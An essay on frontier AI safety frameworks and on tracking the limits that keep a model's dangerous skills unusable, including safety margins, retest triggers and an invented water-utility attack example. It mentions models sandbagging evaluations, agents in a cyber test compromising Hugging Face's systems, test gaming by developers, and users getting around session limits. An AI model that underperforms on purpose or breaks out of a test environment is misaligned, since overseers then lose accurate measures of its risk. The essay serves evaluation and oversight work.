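Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests every leading model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier. It also retests an existing model if the conditions of its use change enough to make the old report inapplicable, for example because users can now fine-tune it. The framework sets no fixed interval between tests. The retesting rule can catch skills that become usable without a new model, but it can miss those unlocked by better scaffolds that outsiders build without telling OpenAI. The company partly allows for this by treating its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

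The framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also lists "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, as a subject for research. This ability is closely related to task length, but OpenAI sets no threshold for it. Yet it accepts "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as a possible reason for considering a model safe. Limited task length can therefore support a safety argument, but OpenAI hasn't stated the length at which that argument would fail. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

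In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version has no fixed schedule and relies on early-warning tests, with an alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If faster progress makes the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level too small, the company can test more often or adjust the threshold. Of the company policies, this one comes closest to defining its safety margin as a length of time.

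Developers can use the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code requires developers to choose trigger points for further tests. These can be based on time, training compute, the compute used to run the model, and access to tools. Developers must leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. They must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now.

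The code doesn't set the size of the margin, and neither does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it complies. OpenAI's example of a margin is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule out that it has. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. An evaluator could include the required value of a gating variable among these conditions.

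| Framework | What prompts a test or report | Does it track specific limits? | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | No | No set size |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new leading model, a much stronger agent or a major change in use | Studies autonomy but sets no threshold | No set size, but results count as a lower bound |
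| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regular tests, with no fixed interval | No general rule | Yes, through alert thresholds |
| EU code, July 2025 | Trigger points that the developer chooses | It can, through run-time compute and tools | Yes, of an "appropriate" size |

OpenAI used its "can't rule it out" rule in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. The rule gave OpenAI about three and a half weeks' head start, and the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. But it could apply the rule only once the model existed, and a margin measured in months would have let it start earlier.

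Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They also note that better scaffolds can require new safeguards even if the model stays the same. They scored the 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the best got 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The assessment predates Anthropic's current policy. It covers written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than its score reflects.

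### When safety rests on weakness

Many decisions to release a model have relied on an inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to cause the harm. It has four steps:

1. To cause the harm, the actor needs the model to complete a certain task.
2. The model fails at that task in tests.
3. The testers tried at least as hard to make it succeed as the actor would.
4. Nothing will turn that failure into a success before the next test.

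Evaluators put most of their effort into steps 2 and 3. A gated skill threatens step 4, because an argument that is correct on the day of the test can be wrong a few months later.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on the models' lack of ability, claiming in its discussion of misalignment that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic accepts a simple argument that a model is too weak to carry out sabotage while that risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add other evidence, such as monitoring and restrictions on what a model can do.

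An inability argument is stronger when it rests on several limits that lift independently. Suppose each limit has a one-in-six chance of lifting before the next test. An argument that rests on a single limit then has a one-in-six chance of failing. If there are three independent limits, and any one of them is enough to prevent the harm, the argument fails only if all three lift, which has a 1-in-216 chance, or about 0.5%. But if one advance would lift all three, the chance is one in six again. A better memory system, for instance, could improve both usable context and task length. Evaluators should therefore count limits as separate only if they have different causes.

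### Two models with the same score

A headline score can't show how many limits are holding a model back. Suppose two models each complete a five-stage task about 3% of the time. The even model succeeds half the time at every stage. The lopsided model, from the earlier five-stage example, succeeds 90% of the time at four stages and 5% of the time at the other. Both calculations use the same assumptions as before.

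| Change | Even model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Someone else does the model's weakest stage | 6.3% | 66% |
| The model's success at its weakest stage rises to 90% | 5.6% | 59% |
| The odds of success quadruple at every stage | 33% | 16% |

The even model is equally weak at every stage, so any stage can count as its weakest. In 30 assisted runs, an evaluator should see about two successes from the even model and 20 from the lopsided one, although the two look the same in unassisted runs.

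The last row shows that the lopsided model isn't always closer to being dangerous. Quadrupling the odds turns a 50% success rate into 80%, but a 5% rate into only 17%. If the odds rise by the same factor at every stage, they have to rise about sevenfold for the even model to complete the whole task half the time and about 20-fold for the lopsided model, so steady general progress would make the even model dangerous first.

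A new tool, a hired specialist or training aimed at one stage could take the lopsided model from 3% to around 60% at once, while the same change would leave the even model below 7%. A rise in general capability is a sensible reason to retest either model, but for the lopsided one the evaluator also has to watch the weak stage and anything that could replace it.

### A one-page report on one harm

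A developer could record all this on a page for each harm. In the invented example below, a criminal group wants to shut down a particular water company's control system. A failed attempt would alert the company, so the group gets only one try.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Small criminal group with programmers but no intrusion experts |
| Success rate the actor needs | One in three |
| Unaided result | 2 successes in 20 runs |
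| Blocking stage | Stage 3 of 5, which takes an expert 128 hours. The other stages take about an hour each |
| Assisted result | 14 successes in 20 runs with stage 3 supplied |
| Ways around the block | Hire an expert or find a tool for stage 3. Splitting it up doesn't work, because each part depends on the others |
| Test conditions | Scaffold chosen on separate tasks, refusals removed, budget set to what the group could afford |

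The second part of the page gives the margin for each gating variable.

| Gating variable | Present value | Required value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length (50% time horizon on similar tasks) | 16 hours | 128 hours | 3 doublings |
| Reliability (success on the other four stages together) | 70% | 67% | None |
| Usable context, with search and notes | 500,000 tokens | 300,000 tokens | None |

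The required values follow from the actor's need to succeed in one attempt out of three. With a horizon of 128 hours, the model would complete stage 3 half the time, so it would have to complete the other stages 67% of the time. The measured 70% is only just enough, and with 20 runs the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Reliability may therefore still be a gate, but it would be unwise to count on it, so the inability argument depends on task length.

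The third part is a forecast made with the method from the previous section. It assumes that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, allows half a doubling for better scaffolds, and keeps the same uncertainties about growth and measurement. In this forecast, the skill becomes usable in about nine months, with an 80% range from three to 25 months. There is a 27% chance that this happens within six months, when the next test is due.

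The page ends with the events that would bring the test forward:

- Any new model or scaffold reaches a 50% horizon of 23 hours on similar tasks, half a doubling above today's.
- The developer lengthens the context window, changes the model's memory or compaction, or allows much larger budgets.
- Someone releases a tool that does a large part of stage 3.
- The developer lets users fine-tune the model or download it.
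- Three months pass.

A longer context window is on the list even though usable context is already sufficient, because it might help the model stay on track for longer. After a small change, the evaluator could first run a few tasks of 16 to 32 hours and repeat the whole evaluation only if the results improve.

### A decision it changes

Suppose the developer's policy requires new safeguards once a model reaches the one-in-three success rate, and that building them takes four months. The model scored 10%, so a developer that looked only at the headline score would release it and test again in six months. If that test found a problem, the safeguards would not be ready until month 10. The forecast puts the chance that the skill will be usable by then at 56%.

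If the developer starts building the safeguards now, they will be ready in month 4, and there is a 13% chance that the skill becomes usable first. The report therefore changes the decision from "release and wait" to "release, start on the safeguards and retest in three months". OpenAI's framework already allows for this, because the company begins work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.

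A developer can also hold back its next model until the safeguards are ready, which would replace much of the risk with a delay. Holding it back wouldn't help if a better scaffold made the skill usable in a model already on sale, and a developer with rivals may find a delay hard to accept. Starting work on the safeguards early makes both problems less likely.

### Whether a general index would be enough

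AI abilities tend to rise together, so a developer might save effort by tracking one general index. There is good evidence for this in task length, since Donahue's general capability scores explained 98% of the variation in METR's horizons. If the horizons in a group of models had a standard deviation of two doublings, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 doublings, or a month of progress at the current pace.

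A general index is a less reassuring guide to other limits. Models that do equally well on short texts can differ clearly on long ones. Claude Fable 5.2 had only a small lead over GPT-6 Astra on a general index but scored twice as high on freelance projects. An index based on standard test conditions also stays the same when an attacker finds a better scaffold or pays for a larger budget.

A strong correlation across models is also weak evidence about any one stage of a particular harm. The index might predict the even model's progress well but miss a change that affects only the lopsided model's weak stage. The index is still useful for deciding when to test, because it takes few resources to compute and is available for most new models. The evaluator needs the stage scores and assisted runs to decide what a low score means.

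### Costs, missed limits and false alarms

Measuring very high reliability takes thousands of attempts, which is impractical for a task that takes an expert weeks. But few of these reports need to measure it, since a much lower success rate is enough for many attackers. The water company example used 40 runs, enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 70% one. Developers should not rely on a safety argument that depends on a model failing at least once in 1,000 attempts.

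Better measurement can also save money elsewhere. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a summary of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, recommends work on precise risk measurement partly because it would reduce the need for large safety margins. In the example, halving the error in the measured horizon would lower the chance of crossing the threshold within three months from 8% to 2%. A developer with a 5% limit on that chance could then wait three months before retesting, but would have to retest sooner with the less precise measurement.

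Evaluators will also miss some limits. If they overlook a gate that is still closed, the skill will become usable later than they forecast, and they will have acted too early. If they overlook a way around a known gate, such as a simpler attack that skips stage 3, they will act too late, so it makes sense to spend more effort looking for workarounds than for additional gates. Evaluators can let the model and human experts attempt the harmful task by any route, and investigate whenever whole runs succeed more often than the stage scores predict.

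A report on gating variables covers one named harm at a time, so it won't find a harm that nobody has thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and such a report does nothing to fix that.

False alarms are a more serious drawback. In the example, there is a 44% chance that the skill still won't be usable in month 10, so almost half of such warnings would look mistaken ten months later. Starting now lowers the chance of being late by 43 percentage points, from 56% to 13%, so it is worth doing if the downside of starting early is less than 43% of the downside of being late. This is clearly the case for a safeguard that takes a small team four months and guards against an attack that could cut off a city's water, but it might not be for a measure that would block thousands of legitimate users.

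Responding at two levels would limit the disruption from false alarms. A successful assisted run would prompt preparation, such as building safeguards and testing more often, while restrictions on users would begin only once the model succeeds unaided or the margin is short. Anthropic suggests something similar for automated research, where earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards.

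Stronger tests can themselves cause harm. In 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. An assisted run takes a model past the stage that would normally stop it, so evaluators should secure the test environment as if the model had no such limit.

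### Publishing the results

If a report names the blocking stage, attackers can learn from it what to buy, build or study. In the water company example, a criminal group that read it would know to hire an expert for stage 3. The developer should keep the name of the stage, the scaffold and the detailed results private. It could still describe the harm in general terms and publish the size of the margin, the forecast and most of the retest triggers. Even "three doublings in task length" reveals something, but much less than the name of the stage.

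Keeping results private makes it harder to hold the developer to account. Zinner gives the example of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration in AI progress at "less than a factor of 2", and the threshold was a factor of 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Readers of the public version couldn't tell how close it was to the threshold.

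Outside reviewers can fill part of this gap. Anthropic's policy requires at least one outside reviewer when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and so much has been cut from the report that readers can't judge its conclusions. For gated skills, this requirement takes effect late, because the warning is useful before a model crosses the threshold. A developer could give reviewers the full page for any harm with a margin of less than, say, a year, and let them publish whether they agree with the forecast.

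### Tuning to the tracked variable

If a 23-hour horizon triggers an expensive test, a developer has an incentive to measure a shorter one. It could choose a mediocre scaffold, allow too few tokens or count ambiguous runs as failures. A developer could also inflate the horizon by accident, by training on tasks so similar to the test that the horizon rises while the harmful skill stays the same.

Song and colleagues recommend keeping test materials secure and up to date so that developers can't game the tests. Evaluators can also measure each limit with two or more sets of tasks, one of which the developer has never seen. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, which scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. It also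 had experts assess the model on a well-protected browser and operating system.

If a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, its score can fall well below a safety threshold even if its ability does not. For such cases, OpenAI proposes using either elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. When sandbagging might explain an apparent limit, the cautious choice is to assume that limit has already been lifted and check whether any other limit still prevents the harm.

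Developers may also limit a gating variable deliberately, for example by ending every session after a few hours. This can be a good safeguard, but evaluators should test whether users can get around it, for instance by saving the agent's notes and starting a new session.
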